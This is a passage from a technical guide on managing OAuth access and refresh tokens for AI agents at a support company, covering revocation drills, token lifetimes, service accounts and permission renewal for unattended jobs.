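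The shared database token needs a separate drill on a test copy, because revoking it cuts off all 40 employees. The auditor revokes it, has an administrator set up a replacement, and measures how long the assistant is unavailable. A company that expects a day of disruption will hesitate to revoke a token on suspicion alone. After the Drift incident, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside connections every week, which limits how long a stolen secret works and gives its staff regular practice at replacing them.

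The support company should decide before the drill how long a delay it can accept. If 60 minutes is acceptable for looking up a customer's record but not for editing it, the MCP server can use introspection before each edit, and the auditor can repeat the drill to check whether the delay for edits has fallen to a few seconds.

### Short lifetimes and unattended agents

Shorter lifetimes reduce the damage from a stolen access token, but make the agent depend more on the authorization server. If the support company cut its access tokens from 60 minutes to 5, each assistant would refresh its token 12 times as often. In a ten-minute outage of the authorization server, every employee would lose access, compared with about one in six with 60-minute tokens. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes across its services and gave up on them as a general solution, because they made its services less reliable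 without removing the risk. Shorter access token lifetimes also don't limit the damage from a stolen refresh token, which at the support company lasts more than 2,000 times as long as an access token.

The company should therefore shorten the refresh token's lifetime first. If an employee's permission ended after 12 hours, a stolen refresh token would work for half a day instead of 90 days, and the 40 employees would each log in once per working day. A daily login seems reasonable when the token gives access to every customer record.

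When an agent's access expires overnight, nobody is there to log in again. Google tells developers not to use a person's credentials for long-running jobs on a server. Its business customers can require users of its cloud services to log in again after 1 to 24 hours, and a job that depends on a user's login then fails. Google also keeps at most 100 refresh tokens for each user and client. If an agent obtained a new one for every job, the 101st would cancel the oldest without warning, and another job might still need it.

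Google's alternative is a service account, which belongs to the program. The program signs a request with its own private key and receives an access token, without a refresh token or a person's involvement. The private key is then the long-lived secret, and anyone who copies it can obtain tokens until an administrator cancels the key. The key should therefore be in hardware or a signing service, and the database should accept the account only from the server that runs the job.

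Some unattended work does need a person's permission, for example when an agent sorts one employee's mail overnight. Watson's draft would help because a client that has its permission's end date can ask the employee to renew it while they are still at work. Watson also suggests a page where users can extend a permission before it runs out. Until servers support this, the support company can keep its own list of end dates and remind employees a week ahead. If an employee doesn't respond, the agent should stop, since the lack of a reply may mean nobody needs the work any more.
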